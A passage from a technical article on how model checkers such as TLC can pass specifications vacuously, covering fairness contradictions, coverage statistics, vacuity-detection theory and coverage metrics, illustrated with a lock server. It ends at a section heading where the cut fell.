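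State constraints can also cut a search short. TLC checks the invariants in a state that violates the constraint but doesn't explore further from it. If someone means to limit the number of waiting clients but types `>` instead of `<`, the constraint may exclude the initial state, and the search ends there. The deadlock check doesn't catch this mistake, because TLC applies it only to states whose successors it computes.

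Occasionally a bug in the tool causes a misleading pass. Shay (2019), in *Why does adding a new step collapse my model to a single state?*, described a payments system with 383 distinct states. After he allowed a server to handle the same request twice, the checks still passed, but with only one distinct state, and he concluded that something must be wrong. Merz ran the same files and got 1,419 states. The cause was a bug in a nightly build of the Toolbox, which appeared only when Shay checked certain temporal properties. The release notes for the TLA+ tools, *Releases*, record a related bug, fixed in version 1.7.0 in 2020, in which TLC did not stop after errors during liveness checking, so a user could wrongly assume that the properties were true.

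### Fairness that contradicts the permitted steps

A design can have many reachable states and still have no behaviours, if its fairness assumptions demand a step that Next forbids. Lamport (2019), in *Proving false with fairness*, answered a user named Philippe Queinnec, who had lost a lot of time to two such problems in a 500-line description and had reduced each to a few lines. With different names, the first is:

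```
Init  ==  x = 0
Next  ==  x' = 1
Spec  ==  Init /\ [][Next]_x /\ WF_x(x' = 3)
```

The middle part of Spec requires every step to set x to 1 or leave it unchanged. The last part is weak fairness for a step that changes x to 3. In TLA+, whether that step is possible depends only on the formula `x' = 3`, not on Next. Fairness therefore requires a step that Next never allows. As with Helwer's description, no behaviour satisfies Spec, and TLC accepts every liveness property, including `<>FALSE`, which means that a contradiction eventually becomes true.

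TLC still reports a violation if the user checks `FALSE` as an invariant. Lamport explained that TLC checks simple safety properties, such as invariants, using only the initial condition and the permitted steps, and ignores the fairness assumptions. This can in principle produce a false alarm. It also means that contradictory fairness assumptions can make liveness properties pass vacuously, but not invariants.

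The general condition that Queinnec's example violates is *machine closure*. Let S be the safety part of a description (the initial condition and the permitted steps) and L its liveness part (the fairness assumptions). The description is machine closed if every finite behaviour σ that satisfies S is the beginning of some infinite behaviour τ that satisfies both:

$$\forall \sigma:\ \sigma \models S \ \Rightarrow\ \exists \tau \text{ extending } \sigma:\ \tau \models S \wedge L.$$

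In a machine-closed specification, fairness can require the system to eventually take some action, but it cannot rule out any finite prefix that the specification otherwise allows. Queinnec's example is an extreme failure of machine closure, because fairness rules out even the prefix containing only the initial state.

Lamport advises assuming fairness only for actions that imply Next, meaning that Next permits every step of the action. This guarantees machine closure, because Next allows any possible action that fairness requires. An imaginary scheduler can therefore take the fair actions in turn and never get stuck.

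Contradictions that exclude only some behaviours are harder to notice. Suppose the author of the lock server defines Grant correctly and assumes strong fairness for it, but forgets to include it in Next. TLC finds the same four states as with the broken Grant, yet the liveness check now passes. Once a client has asked for the lock, Grant is enabled by its own definition, so the fairness assumption requires a Grant step, but Next doesn't allow one. Every behaviour in which anyone asks for the lock therefore violates the fairness assumption, leaving only the behaviour in which nobody ever asks.

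Some users write fairness assumptions for formulas that aren't actions of the design. 钱晨 got the liveness check of a commit protocol to pass by assuming strong fairness for a new formula that completes the coordinator's set of confirmations in a single step. Such a pass is meaningful only if Next allows the coordinator to complete the set from the states where the fairness assumption requires it.

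One can check whether Next permits every step of an action A, but the check itself can pass vacuously. Lamport first suggested testing whether the safety part of the description satisfies `[][A]_vars`, then corrected himself, because that tests the converse, whether every permitted step is an A step. The reversed check starts from Init, allows only A steps, and checks `[][Next]_vars`. Lamport warned that this passes vacuously if A isn't possible in any initial state. Grant isn't, since nobody is waiting at the start. The check must instead start from every state that satisfies a suitable invariant. For the lock server, the invariant can be that at most one client holds the lock and no client is both waiting and holding, which covers all eight states. From the state in which only a is waiting, TLC then finds a Grant step that Next doesn't permit.

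### When a search limit has the same effect

In Queinnec's second example, the design model is machine closed, and a state constraint causes the problem. The variable x starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each step, and weak fairness requires it to keep rising. The constraint stops exploration once x exceeds 2, so no infinite path within the limit satisfies the fairness assumption, and TLC again accepts `<>FALSE`. Lamport replied that he had thought it obvious that constraints can hide errors, and asked where the documentation should say so if it wasn't. Since version 1.7.0, the Toolbox has warned users who check liveness under a constraint.

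Moving the limit into the design doesn't solve this. Vanlightly restricted the actions themselves in a system where a counter rises whenever a node starts, and found that liveness was still broken because the system eventually stopped moving. On the lock server, if Grant stops after three grants, a fourth request waits forever, and TLC reports a violation that the real design doesn't have. If Request stops after three requests, TLC can miss a real violation. Even if Grant's fairness is weakened so that a can starve b in the unlimited design, the check passes, because a soon runs out of requests and b gets its turn.

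Helwer and Queinnec had both asked for a warning about empty descriptions. The TLA⁺ Foundation's *June 2025 Monthly Development Update* (2025) announced a new warning, added by TLC developer Markus Kuppe, for liveness properties that are trivially true. The warning may not help with partial contradictions. When Next lacks Grant, nothing is wrong with the liveness property itself, but it passes because too few behaviours remain.

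### What TLC's statistics reveal

Merz replied to Helwer that it is mandatory to check the number of distinct states and the coverage information. He also recommended the passage headed "Be Suspicious of Success" in Lamport's book *Specifying Systems*. Lamport's example is a protocol that sends values over an unreliable channel. If the specification omits the action that sends a new value, the protocol still meets its correctness condition, because that condition doesn't require any value to be sent.

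The next table gives these statistics for the lock server with two clients, including two faulty versions not yet discussed. The mutual exclusion check passes in every row. The counts assume that TLC completes its search with the deadlock check off.

| Version | Distinct states | Steps found (Request / Grant / Release) | Has a deadlock | Liveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 6 / 4 / 4 | No | Passes |
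| Grant can never happen | 4 | 4 / 0 / 0 | Yes | Fails |
| Request can never happen | 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | Yes | Passes |
| Grant missing from Next, fairness kept | 4 | 4 / not listed / 0 | Yes | Passes |
| Release can never happen | 8 | 6 / 4 / 0 | Yes | Fails |
| Clients can ask only while the lock is free | 8 | 4 / 4 / 4 | No | Passes |

The number of distinct states is useful mainly to someone who knows what to expect. Shay had a figure from before his change. For the lock server, one can count the combinations by hand. An author with such a figure can have TLC enforce it, since TLC can read its own statistics inside a formula and evaluate a condition at the end of the run:

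```
EnoughStates  ==  TLCGet("distinct") >= 8
```

However, a design can have the right number of states and still be wrong. Without Release, for instance, all eight states are still reachable.

*Action coverage*, the record of which actions TLC took while exploring, is more specific. The Toolbox highlights actions with a count of zero in yellow, and according to its help page, a zero usually indicates an error. On the command line, TLC collects this information only with the `-coverage` option. Action coverage can expose dead actions even without a liveness property. SysMoBench, a benchmark that compares generated designs with running systems, uses it in scoring. Action coverage measures how much of the design model TLC exercised, not how much of it the properties constrain.

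The list includes only the actions in Next. If Grant is missing from Next, it has no row, and only the zero for Release, which depends on Grant, points to the omission. A zero can also mean that the constants are too small for the action to happen.

A count of zero distinct states for an action can be harmless. For each action, TLC reports both the total number of states it produced and the number of *distinct* states first discovered through it. In the Levchenko thread, the user thought that an action for resending requests never happened because TLC showed 0 distinct states for it, but the action had produced 31,440 states, all of which TLC had already found by other routes. Similarly, Release happens four times in the correct lock server, but it always leads back to a state that TLC found earlier.

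Other warnings are misleading. In *Spurious coverage warning in TLC*, Jonathan reported a yellow warning in a correct two-process design. It pointed to the line that lists the variables, which isn't an action. Another user had told Jonathan about his own habit of ignoring such warnings, which could lead someone to overlook a real one. Version 1.6.0 of the tools fixed this bug.

Ettinger (2021), in *action never enabled*, described a currency exchange with two actions, one for trading in each direction. TLC warned that the second action was never enabled. When he swapped their order, TLC issued the same warning about the other one. Another user guessed, and Kuppe confirmed, that the first action broke an invariant and TLC stopped before trying the second. The option `-continue` makes TLC carry on after a violation. Coverage figures from an interrupted search reflect only what TLC had done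 so far, so they don't establish that an action is impossible.

An action can also happen in some of the intended situations but not in others. Yang (2020), in *how to make sure action in tla is expressed as it would*, asked how to find such a mistake, and nobody in the thread had an answer. In his example, an action should lead from state s7 to s8 and from s10 to s11, but because of an error it happens only in s7. Its coverage isn't zero, and no property fails.

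The last row of the table is an instance of Yang's problem. The author has added the condition `holds = {}` to the guard on Request, so a client can't ask for the lock while another client has it. All eight states are still reachable, since both clients can ask before either gets the lock. Every action happens, there is no deadlock, and both properties pass. The only difference in the table is that TLC finds four Request steps where the correct design has six, and few people would know to expect six.

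### Checking properties that ought to fail

Lamport told Queinnec that when a description excludes behaviours it should allow, the only way to find the error is to check a property the description shouldn't satisfy. The basic technique is to choose a situation that should be possible and have TLC check the invariant that it never occurs. If the design is right, the check fails, and the counterexample is a *witness*, a run that leads to the situation.

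For example, checking the invariant `holds = {}` tests whether anyone can get the lock. On the correct server, TLC returns a run of three states in which `a` is idle, then waiting, then holding the lock. On the servers where Grant or Request can never happen, the invariant passes, which shows that no one can get the lock. Merz suggested the same test to Helwer, who could have checked the invariant that no user has any permissions.

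The technique also helps locate a fault. Levchenko's action needed a response with the status "SUSPENDED". Merz advised him to check the invariant that no such response exists and, if that passed, the stronger invariant that the list of responses is always empty. Each result narrows down which part of the guard is never true. Levchenko had found a cruder method, which was to add an expression that TLC couldn't evaluate to the action, just after the condition he was interested in. TLC would then crash and print the run that had got there.

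The kind of property matters. For the server with requests restricted to times when the lock is free, an invariant about states is no use, because a state in which a holds the lock and b is waiting is reachable with or without the restriction. The restriction affects a *step*, so the test must describe one:

```
NobodyAsksWhileHeld  ==
    [][holds # {} => waiting' \subseteq waiting]_<<waiting, holds>>
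```

Under this property, the set of waiting clients never grows while a client holds the lock. TLC refutes the property on the correct server with a run in which client a gets the lock and client b then asks for it. The property passes on the restricted server.

Contradictory fairness needs a different test, because TLC ignores fairness when it checks invariants. If Grant is missing from the server's Next, the invariant that nobody ever waits still fails. TLC produces a run in which a asks for the lock, even though no behaviour that satisfies the fairness assumption begins that way. A deliberately false liveness property does detect the problem. One example is `<>[](waiting = {})`, which means that from some point on, nobody is ever waiting. It should fail, since clients can keep asking for the lock forever. With Grant missing from Next it passes, because the fairness assumption rules out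 every run with a request. The simpler test `<>FALSE` detects only assumptions that no behaviour can satisfy. It fails here, as it would on a healthy design, because the behaviour in which nobody asks still satisfies every assumption.

These tests need separate runs because TLC normally stops at the first violation. A false invariant in the main configuration would end the search before TLC had checked the real properties, and would distort the coverage figures as it did for Ettinger. A violation is also the desired result in these tests, so a script or a hurried reader looking only for the message that TLC found no error would misinterpret the outcome. Each test covers only the situation its author thought of. Someone who never considers that a client might ask for a lock that is already taken won't write `NobodyAsksWhileHeld`.

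## Detecting formulas that hold for an uninteresting reason

Vacuity detection is less work for the author than writing deliberately false properties, because the tool builds its tests from a property that has already passed. The tool changes part of the formula to make it stronger, then runs the checker again. If the stronger formula also passes, the part the tool changed did not affect the original result.

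### Antecedent failure

The simplest vacuous passes come from implications whose condition is never true, like the liveness property on the lock server with the broken Request. Beatty and Bryant described this as *antecedent failure* in 1994, according to Gurfinkel and Chechik's *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010).

Three years later, Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, at IBM's Haifa research laboratory, extended the idea to other temporal formulas. In *Regular Vacuity* (2005), Bustan, Flaisher and colleagues quote the IBM team's estimate that "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. The team added that these passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment (the assumptions about the circuit's inputs). The 20% figure is based on the team's experience rather than an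 experiment, and it applies before anyone has debugged the properties.

The IBM algorithm handles a restricted class of formulas, in which at most one side of each "and", "or" or "implies" counts as interesting. It works as follows:

1. Follow the interesting sides down to the smallest interesting part of the formula.
2. Replace that part with "false", or with "true" if it lies under an odd number of negations.
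3. Check the new formula. If it passes, the original pass was vacuous.
4. If it fails, show the user the counterexample, which the team called an *interesting witness*.

The run in step 4 satisfies the original property, because the design does, but it violates the stronger formula. Replacing the part therefore changes whether the formula holds on that run. For "every request is eventually followed by a grant", an interesting witness is a run that contains a request and, later, a grant. The user gets this run with one extra check.

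### Why one replacement is enough

Kupferman and Vardi (1999) lifted the restriction to interesting parts. In their definition, a subformula ψ *does not affect* a formula φ in a system M if replacing ψ with anything else leaves the verdict unchanged:

$$\text{for every formula } x:\quad M \models \varphi \iff M \models \varphi[\psi \leftarrow x].$$

Here φ[ψ ← x] is φ with x in place of ψ. The system satisfies φ vacuously if it satisfies φ and at least one subformula does not affect φ.

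Taken literally, the definition requires infinitely many checks. If ψ occurs only once, a single check is usually enough because of ψ's *polarity*, which is positive if ψ is inside an even number of negations and negative if the number is odd. The left side of an implication counts as inside one negation, since "p implies q" means "not p, or q".

Suppose the polarity is positive, and imagine making ψ true in more situations than before. "And", "or", "always", "eventually" and "next" all pass the change on in the same direction: a formula built with them may become true in more situations, but never in fewer. A negation reverses the direction and a second negation restores it. With an even number of negations, then, making ψ true more often can only make φ true more often. Nothing is true less often than "false" or more often than "true", which gives

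$$\varphi[\psi \leftarrow \text{false}] \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi[\psi \leftarrow x] \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi[\psi \leftarrow \text{true}].$$

If ψ has positive polarity in φ, checking φ with ψ replaced by "false" is enough to determine whether ψ affects φ. If the design satisfies the resulting formula, it satisfies φ with any replacement for ψ, so ψ does not affect φ. If the design violates it, replacing ψ with "false" changes the verdict. If ψ has negative polarity, the implications reverse and the replacement to check is "true".

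The argument also holds for a subformula that occurs several times with the same polarity. It fails for "p if and only if q" and for "exclusive or", where even a single occurrence of p has both polarities. Bustan and colleagues point out that industrial property languages include such operators.

Testing each subformula this way takes at most one ordinary check, so testing them all takes at most the time of one check multiplied by the length of the formula. Purandare and Somenzi observe in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that replacing only the leaves, the formula's smallest parts, is enough to find out whether it passes vacuously at all. This is because a formula that still passes when "false" replaces a large part will pass with anything in that place, including the same part with one leaf changed.

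### The lock server again

The liveness property of the lock server, for a client c, is

```
[](c \in waiting  =>  <>(c \in holds))
```

The original property has two leaves. The leaf "c holds the lock" has positive polarity, so we replace it with "false". "Eventually false" is equivalent to false, so the formula becomes "c is never waiting". The leaf "c is waiting" has negative polarity, so we replace it with "true", and the formula becomes "at every moment, c will hold the lock now or later". The table gives the results for the four versions from the previous section in which the original property passes.

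| Version | "Holds" replaced by false | "Waiting" replaced by true | Original pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fails | Fails | Not vacuous |
| Request can never happen | Passes | Fails | Vacuous |
| Grant missing from Next, fairness kept | Passes | Fails | Vacuous |
| Clients can ask only while the lock is free | Fails | Fails | Not vacuous |

In TLC, simplifying `[](c \in waiting => <>FALSE)` to "c is never waiting" would hide the vacuous pass. The simplified formula is an invariant, so TLC would check it without the fairness assumptions, and it would fail on the server with Grant missing from Next. The original formula is a liveness property, so TLC checks it with them. It passes on that server, which reveals the vacuity.

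Both versions fail on the correct eight-state server. For the invariant, TLC returns only two states, one with every client idle and one with a client waiting. For the liveness version, it returns an infinite run that satisfies the fairness assumptions, such as one in which client a repeatedly requests, gets and releases the lock. This run is an interesting witness because it includes the grant that the property is about.

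The mutual exclusion property `~(a \in holds /\ b \in holds)` has two leaves with negative polarity. Replacing the first with "true" gives "b never holds the lock", which fails on the correct server and passes on every version in which nobody can get the lock. An author who has written no liveness property can therefore still find a dead Grant this way. The equivalent property `Cardinality(holds) <= 1` does not allow this check, because it contains no smaller formula to replace.

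Quantifiers can also hide a problem. Most authors would write the liveness property once, for all c in `Clients`, so a replacement inside it applies to every client. If a mistake prevents only client a from asking for the lock, the stronger formula still fails because of client b, so the check misses the mistake. To find it, the author has to check each client's property separately.

The method also detects the empty requirement from the first section, that every waiting client is eventually waiting or holding. Replacing "holding" with "false" leaves the requirement that every waiting client is eventually waiting, which is true of any design. Replacing the second "waiting" with "false" instead gives the liveness property the author should have written, that every waiting client is eventually holding, and this also passes on the correct server.

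### When the same subformula occurs more than once

The property "always (if a holds the lock, then a holds it in the next state)" is true of the version in which Release can never happen, and it plainly depends on who holds the lock. But "a holds the lock" occurs twice, with opposite polarities. Replacing both occurrences with "true" turns the formula into "true implies true", and replacing both with "false" turns it into "false implies false". Both formulas pass on any design, so a test that relied on them would always classify the property as vacuous.

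The obvious remedy, going back to the definition and allowing any formula as a replacement, can make the verdict depend on irrelevant parts of the design. This is one of the difficulties that Gurfinkel and Chechik describe, building on work by Armoni and colleagues (2003). In the version where Request can never happen, the server stays in one state forever, so any formula about it keeps the same value. The property passes whatever replaces "a holds the lock", so the pass is vacuous under the definition. If the design also includes the heartbeat from the previous section, a bit that flips independently of the clients, then replacing "a holds the lock" with "the bit is 1" gives a formula that fails as soon as the bit returns to 0. The pass is then no longer vacuous, although the heartbeat has nothing to do with the lock.

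Adding operators to the logic can make a vacuous formula non-vacuous. Gurfinkel and Chechik give a formula that is vacuous in ordinary linear temporal logic but not once the logic has an operator for "in the previous state", because that operator provides new replacements for a subformula.

Armoni and colleagues proposed replacing the subformula with a new proposition x that can be true or false at each moment of a run, even when the run returns to a state it has visited before. The pass is vacuous only if the property holds for every choice of values. In the lock example, x can be true now and false in the next state, which violates the property with or without the heartbeat. This freedom adds little computation in linear-time logics, which describe single runs and include those of TLA+ and Alloy 6, because the checker can choose the values of x as it searches for a run that violates the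 property.

A thorough tool would supplement this definition with a test that replaces one occurrence at a time, because each misses cases that the other catches. On the server where nobody can ask for the lock, the property depends on "a holds the lock" under this definition, even though a never holds it. Replacing only the second occurrence with "false" gives "a never holds the lock", which passes and reveals the antecedent failure. But testing occurrences one at a time misses some tautologies. On the correct server, "a holds the lock or a does not hold the lock" fails after either single replacement, but replacing both occurrences with the same x always gives a true formula.

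#### Branching time

For logics such as CTL, which can also describe the alternatives open to a system at each point, Armoni's definition can give different verdicts on designs that satisfy exactly the same formulas. Gurfinkel and Chechik use the property that p always has the same value in all successors of a state. In a design where every state has exactly one successor, the property passes whatever x replaces p. Splitting a successor into two identical copies does not change the truth of any CTL formula, but the property now fails when x is true in one copy and false in the other.

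Their definition, *bisimulation vacuity*, requires the property to hold for every choice of x in every design bisimilar to the original. It agrees with Armoni's definition for linear-time formulas. It also agrees with the original definition if the subformula occurs only once or always with the same polarity, and in those cases the single replacement is enough.

Bisimulation vacuity is hard to detect in general. Suppose a design has one state that repeats forever, and a formula's only proposition is p. Once x replaces p, the equivalent designs include every possible arrangement of x, so the formula passes vacuously exactly when it is a tautology. A vacuity detector for CTL must therefore be able to recognize any tautology of this kind, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

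#### Patterns of events

Hardware engineers often write properties with regular expressions, which describe sequences of events. Bustan and colleagues give the example of a property requiring an acknowledgement exactly three cycles after a request. A circuit whose acknowledgement signal is always on satisfies this property, even though requests have no influence on the signal. Detecting this requires replacing the pattern "a request, then two cycles of anything" with a variable x. Because a pattern picks out intervals, each with a start and an end, x ranges over sets of *pairs* of moments. Bustan and colleagues proved that the question remains decidable, but answering it takes exponentially more computation than ordinary checking.

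Which part of a pattern the tool replaces also matters. Suppose a property requires a grant right after the sequence "a request, then any number of cycles without an acknowledgement, then an acknowledgement". A faulty circuit ignores acknowledgements and turns the grant signal on permanently right after a request. Replacing the whole pattern misses this fault, because the property can then fail before the request, when there is no grant. The tool exposes the fault only if it replaces just the part after the request.

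Bustan and colleagues also considered definitions that require less computation to check, one of which allows only replacement intervals as long as the original pattern. These definitions report more passes as vacuous. If q is false for the first three cycles and true from then on, "if the run starts with a, b, c, then q follows" passes just because the pattern is three cycles long. The easier-to-check definitions report this pass as vacuous, but the general one does not.

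The next table gives the worst-case complexity of testing one subformula or pattern. The logic CTL* includes both CTL and linear temporal logic.

| Case | Cost |
|---|---|
| Only one polarity | One ordinary check |
| Both polarities, linear time (Armoni and colleagues) | Polynomial memory, as for an ordinary check |
| Both polarities, CTL (Gurfinkel and Chechik) | Exponential time |
| Both polarities, CTL* (Gurfinkel and Chechik) | Doubly exponential time |
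| Pattern with both polarities, linear time (Bustan and colleagues) | At most exponential memory, at least as hard as nondeterministic exponential time |

The computationally demanding cases may be uncommon. Bustan and colleagues found few industrial examples that use the same pattern with both polarities, and the one they quote describes the ticking of a clock. For patterns with one polarity, the tool can substitute "any sequence" or "no sequence" and run a single check. *Semantic Vacuity* (2015) presents a later algorithm for linear-time properties and reports that it was efficient on real-world examples.

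### What thorough checking costs and finds

Purandare and Somenzi tested whether it is worth replacing every leaf of a formula, since the IBM method replaces only one part. They used 588 CTL formulas about 88 design models, including processor components, communication protocols and puzzles, and 470 of the formulas passed. Replacing their leaves one at a time produced 2,880 stronger formulas, of which 547 (19%) also passed. These came from 100 (21%) of the 470 original formulas that had passed. The IBM method, which applied to 411 of the 588 formulas, found only 34 vacuous passes.

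One design accounted for 128 of the 547 stronger formulas that passed, and three designs accounted for almost half, so the 19% is weak evidence about a typical design.

Purandare and Somenzi evaluated each formula together with all its replacement variants, working from the leaves of the parse tree upward. By the same argument as for polarity, the states that satisfy a variant are either a subset or a superset of those that satisfy the original, so the program can use the result for one to compute the other faster. The total time was usually close to that of an ordinary check and occasionally shorter, though in the worst case the work still grows with the square of the formula's length. Someone who writes replacements by hand for TLC can't reuse results this way.

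Purandare and Somenzi's best example is a floating-point multiplier. One property required that if an operation starts and both inputs are valid, the output is valid. "Valid" excluded denormals, a class of very small numbers that this simplified multiplier doesn't support. The IBM method reported nothing. Replacing the leaves of this property gave 24 stronger formulas, and 20 of them passed. Examining these, Purandare and Somenzi found that the environment never assigned a value to the input that starts an operation, and that an overflow could corrupt the highest bit of the exponent. They also found that the output is always valid, so the property didn't need its conditions.

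In another design, which averages the smallest and largest numbers in a stream, the passing replacements revealed no error but suggested a stronger property. In a third, the dining philosophers puzzle, they revealed nothing useful. Neighbours in the puzzle share chopsticks, and each philosopher holds the left one, the right one, both or neither. The property required that no philosopher be in the state "right" or "both" while the neighbour on that side is in "left" or "both". If the design stores each philosopher's state as two bits, one per chopstick, then "right or both" means that the bit for the right chopstick is 1. The replacements passed because the property is equivalent to a shorter formula, and using that formula would not have improved the verification.

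Purandare and Somenzi judged that most of the vacuous passes led to better verification. They did not report how many of the 100 formulas led them to find an error.

### Does a vacuous pass always mean a mistake?

The multiplier and philosophers examples are hard to reconcile with the IBM team's remark that vacuous passes always point to a real problem. *Temporal antecedent failure* reports that engineers do not consider every vacuity they find in practice to be a problem. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, repeats the point and adds that under some definitions a user may wait a long time for results of no interest. Shoham Ben-David was also a member of the IBM team that made the earlier remark.

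The difference in method may explain much of this. The IBM algorithm makes one drastic change to a carefully chosen part of the formula, so if the formula still passes, the problem is likely to be serious. Replacing every leaf also finds redundant conditions and roundabout wording. *Temporal antecedent failure* returns toward the narrower idea and extends antecedent failure to conditions that involve time.

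The most useful output for someone reviewing a generated design is the stronger formula. For example, "no client ever waits" is clearly wrong for a lock server, while "the output is always valid" may be a welcome fact about a multiplier. Reviewers need to know what the system is for to tell whether the formula reveals a problem, but this is much easier than guessing what might be wrong from a success message alone.

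### Weak and missing properties

Vacuity detection can find parts of a property that don't affect whether it holds, but it can't determine whether the remaining parts are strict enough. Samer and Veith (2004), in *Parameterized Vacuity*, argue that the usual definition covers only extreme cases, in which the subformula has no influence. Suppose a server answers every request in the next step. The property that it eventually answers passes non-vacuously, because replacing the answer with "false" makes the property fail. Yet the property would also hold for a server that takes a million steps to answer. Purandare and Somenzi suggest extending the method by also strengthening operators, for instance from "the system can reach q" to "the system always reaches q".

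Replacing parts of a formula can detect vacuity only in properties that someone has written. In the lock server where Release can never happen, mutual exclusion passes non-vacuously because either client can get the lock first. That client then keeps the lock forever, but without a liveness property, no replacement will reveal this.

Over-constraint can escape the test for a similar reason. If clients can ask for the lock only while it is free, both properties pass and every replacement fails, as in the correct design. The test requires only that some client waits and then gets the lock, which still happens. The model lacks the runs in which a client asks while another holds the lock, but neither property mentions that situation.

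### Properties written by a language model

*LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of vacuity to properties that a language model writes. GPT-4o receives a summary of a hardware design and its documentation, generates security properties, discards those it classifies as vacuous, and translates the rest into SystemVerilog assertions. JasperGold, a commercial model checker, then tests the assertions.

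GPT-4o generated 450 properties across eight hardware blocks, and the researchers counted 377 as correct. The vacuity filter removed 20 of these 377, about 5%, leaving 357.

This 5% is not comparable to IBM's 20% because the filter relies on a language model's judgment rather than replacing subformulas and running the model checker. Its prompt lists nine theorems from the literature and asks whether each property is vacuous. Only some of the theorems could serve as a test. Several of the others state how much time or memory a computation needs, so no individual property can satisfy or violate them. The instructions also conflict. Under the prompt, a property is non-vacuous if it fails at least one of the nine conditions, but under the researchers' explanation, a property that violates one is vacuous.

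A more basic difficulty is that vacuity depends on the design as well as the formula. Ankireddy and colleagues give the example of an assertion that whenever a certain counter is above 1, it decreases by 1 in the next cycle. They call it "potentially vacuous" because the counter might be stuck at 0 or 1. By the replacement theorem, JasperGold could have settled this by checking one more assertion, that the counter never exceeds 1.

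## Coverage and mutation as measures of what the properties constrain

While vacuity detection changes the property, *coverage* methods change the design and check it against the same properties, to find parts that could be different without causing a failure. If an author checks only mutual exclusion on the lock server, for example, the server could ignore every request and still pass.

In software testing, coverage usually means the share of a program that the tests run. This measure is useless in model checking, because the checker explores every reachable state whichever property it is checking. Every property would score 100%, as Hoskote notes in *Property coverage in formal verification*, an Intel patent.

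### State coverage

Hoskote, Kam and colleagues (1999), in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking*, proposed a measure based on small changes to the design. Let M be a design that satisfies a property φ, and let q be a statement that is true or false in each state, such as "a holds the lock". Write M with the value of q flipped in state s alone as M̃ with subscripts s and q. Then

$$s \text{ is } q\text{-covered by } \varphi \iff \tilde{M}_{s,q} \not\models \varphi.$$

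A property φ covers a state s if flipping the value that φ checks in s makes φ fail. The flip changes nothing else, so the transitions between states stay the same. Coverage is the share of reachable states that the properties cover.

Suppose mutual exclusion is the only property checked on the lock server, and q is "a holds the lock". Flipping q breaks the property only in the two states where b holds the lock, one with a idle and one with a waiting, so coverage is 2 of 8 states. If q is "a is waiting", coverage is 0 of 8, because mutual exclusion doesn't mention waiting.

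Adding the liveness property raises coverage for "a holds the lock" to 4 of 8. The lock is free in the other four states. Flipping q there gives a the lock without a Grant step, and neither property forbids this. The missing requirement is that a client gets the lock only if it was already waiting:

```
OnlyAfterAsking  ==
    [][holds' \subseteq holds \cup waiting]_<<waiting, holds>>
```

| Properties checked | Coverage for "a holds the lock" | Coverage for "a is waiting" |
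|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Mutual exclusion and liveness | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Mutual exclusion, liveness and OnlyAfterAsking | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The remaining gaps suggest that more properties are missing. In two of the three states still uncovered for "a is waiting", a holds the lock. No property requires the server to remove a client from `waiting` when it grants the lock.

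Coverage can also reveal a dead action. If Grant can never happen, b never holds the lock, so mutual exclusion covers none of the four reachable states for "a holds the lock". Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi write in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* that an empty set of covered states may indicate vacuity. But the server that lets clients ask only while the lock is free has the same coverage figures as the correct one. State coverage measures how tightly the properties constrain the states that exist, so it can miss steps that the design lacks.

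Chockler and colleagues also consider flipping a variable that determines what happens next. Steps that led to s then go to the state that differs from s only in q. For mutual exclusion on the lock server, the figures remain 2 and 0. Grant requires that nobody holds the lock, so only the flip itself can produce two holders.

A run may visit a state many times, so it also matters whether the flip applies to every visit or only one. For example, a design may have a single state, repeated forever, in which a lamp is on. The property that the lamp is eventually on fails if the flip applies to every visit, but passes if it applies to only one. The property that the lamp is either always on or always off passes in the first case and fails in the second. Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues proved in *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking* that neither way of flipping catches everything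 the other does.

### Results and costs on hardware

Hoskote reports results for three circuits from a microprocessor. One was a buffer that stores incoming entries by priority. Its properties were supposed to specify how many entries it would hold after every combination of stored and arriving entries. The uncovered states revealed a missing case, in which low-priority entries arrive at an empty buffer. A property added for this case failed, exposing a bug in the buffer.

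Another circuit was a circular queue with a bit that toggles whenever the read or write pointer wraps around. The original properties covered 60% of the states for this bit, and adding three more still left some uncovered. A run leading to an uncovered state then showed that no property checked the bit if the queue stalled just as the write pointer wrapped around. A property for this case passed and brought coverage to 100%. The engineers also reached 100% on the third circuit, a pipeline. Measuring coverage led to better properties for all three circuits, but the patent reports a bug in only one.

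These percentages don't quite follow the definition above. If several states on a path could fulfil an "eventually", flipping any one of them leaves the property true, so the definition counts none of them as covered, but Hoskote's algorithm counts the first. The algorithm's result also depends on how the property is worded. Chockler and colleagues point out that it would count every state where q is true as covered by "q or not q", a formula that cannot fail.

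The advantage of Hoskote's algorithm is speed, since its cost is of the same order as an ordinary check. Applying the definition directly takes one check per state, or 8,000 for the larger version of Merz's allocator. The flipped designs are almost identical, however, so a program can share most of the work. Chockler and colleagues give an algorithm whose average running time is proportional to

$$|M| \cdot |\varphi| \cdot \log |M|,$$

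where |M| and |φ| are the sizes of the design and the formula. One ordinary check takes time proportional to |M| · |φ|, and the logarithm (to base 2) of 8,000 is about 13. The average is a theoretical one over random values of q, not a measured time. In an experiment on a small processor, Kühne, Große and Drechsler, in *Improving the Quality of Bounded Model Checking by Means of Coverage Estimation*, found that estimating coverage cost about as much as the verification.

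Someone must still read the list of uncovered states. Hoskote's tool lets users exclude the ones that don't matter before it computes the percentage. In *Attention-based Coverage Metrics*, Ben-David, Chockler and Kupferman propose weighting the changes by importance.

### Deleting part of the design

Deleting an action or a line is often a more natural change than flipping a value, but we then learn nothing from the usual check, because a design with fewer possible steps has fewer behaviours, and a property that held for all the original behaviours still holds for those that remain.

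Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi solve this in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* by testing whether the property passes *vacuously* on the reduced design. The property covers the deleted part if it passed non-vacuously before the deletion but passes vacuously after it. On the lock server, mutual exclusion covers Request and Grant in this sense, because deleting either one means nobody ever gets the lock. It doesn't cover Release, because it still passes non-vacuously when nobody can release the lock.

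The checker can try every deletion in one search. Chockler and colleagues add a variable that selects which line to skip. The checker explores every initial value of this variable, and the value stays fixed throughout each behaviour.

In TLA+, deleting an action removes behaviours only if the fairness assumptions stay the same. If the author deletes Release from both Next and the fairness assumptions, a client may keep the lock forever, and the liveness property fails. If the author deletes it only from Next, the liveness property passes vacuously, as it does when Grant is missing from Next.

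### How vacuity and coverage are related

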